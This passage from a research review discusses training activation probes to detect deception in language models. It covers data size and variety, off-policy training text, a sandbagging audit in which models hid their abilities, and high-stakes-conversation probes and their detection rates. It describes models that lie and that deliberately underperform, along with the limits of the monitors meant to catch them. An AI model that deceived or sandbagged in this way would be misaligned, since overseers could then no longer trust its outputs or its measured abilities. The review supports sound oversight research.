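A training set's size and variety normally grow together, so Hollinsworth and colleagues varied them separately. On the first collection of agent jobs, performance kept improving up to the full training set. Increasing the training set from 39,000 transcripts to about 153,000 raised the linear probes' AUROC by 0.003 to 0.007, and one of the more flexible probes gained 0.175 on Kimi K3.

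They also held the number of transcripts fixed and drew them from one to 28 families of data. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one raised the AUROC by up to 0.049. Varying the number of families changed the AUROC by at most 0.015 with 15,000 transcripts and at most 0.005 with 39,000.

Variety mattered less than Kumar's experiment with writing styles would suggest, but the two results are compatible. No family was large enough to supply 39,000 transcripts, so at that size the researchers could compare only 14 families with 28, and a set of 14 is already varied. Even a single family may include many topics and follow-up questions, whereas Kumar's narrow training set had only one style.

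More varied training data can also fail to help because of how the probe uses it. Al Zami and colleagues added to the 30 questions that their characters answered. When they added 30 questions of the same form, the persona direction averaged 0.904 on Llama's five lie datasets. When they added 30 varied questions instead, the median was 0.890. Using all 120 new questions lowered the score on denials of knowledge by 0.134, mostly because some of the questions led honest characters to say truthfully that they didn't know. The persona direction is also a difference of means, so extra spread in the training data doesn't improve it.

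### Text the model did not write

Large training sets usually contain text the model didn't write, because such text is much easier to collect than the model's own lies. Al Zami and colleagues cite *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, by Kirch and colleagues (2026), for the finding that training on this text makes probes generalize worse.

Their results also support this. They trained one Llama probe on 550 instruction-pair examples and another on 3,285 of Llama's own replies, about half of them lies. Neither used labels from the five target datasets, on which the first averaged 0.778 and the second 0.878. The fact that Llama wrote the replies may explain only part of the gain, since the second training set was also larger and contained real lies instead of statements inserted after an instruction.

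Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results even though most of the models they probed had written none of the training data, and the rest had written at most 3% of it. Authorship may matter less for their labels, because a model can usually recognize the falsehood by reading the transcript. Recognizing the falsehood would not help a probe that needs to detect the decision to deceive.

Sometimes a developer can't label the model's own text at all. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team had to find out which models were hiding their abilities. In a later analysis, the researchers trained sandbagging probes on maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, although even its honest answers could look like underperformance next to the stronger models' answers. Using the suspect models' own answers was a worse option, because until the team could train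 those models, it had no task on which it could be sure they were doing their best, and so no trustworthy honest examples.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) made the clearest attempt to filter word cues out of training data, but for probes that detect high-stakes conversations rather than deception. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, they trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice.

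The first training examples GPT-4o wrote relied too much on particular words. The researchers therefore had it invent a range of situations first, then write several messages for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. They removed examples with ambiguous labels, as well as those that a classifier that only counts words could classify from telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial".

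The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations with real users. McKenzie and colleagues fitted the probes without labels from those datasets, but used labelled development examples from four of them to choose the probe type. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so part of the score may reflect how GPT-4o defines "high-stakes".

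Filtering did not remove every cue. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

McKenzie and colleagues then trained the probes further on labelled examples from the target datasets, and 32 examples were enough to improve them. Updating the broadly trained probe worked better than training a new one on the target examples alone, even when there were 256. If the same holds for deception, a developer who catches the first few lies of a new kind would do better to update the existing probe than to train a new one.
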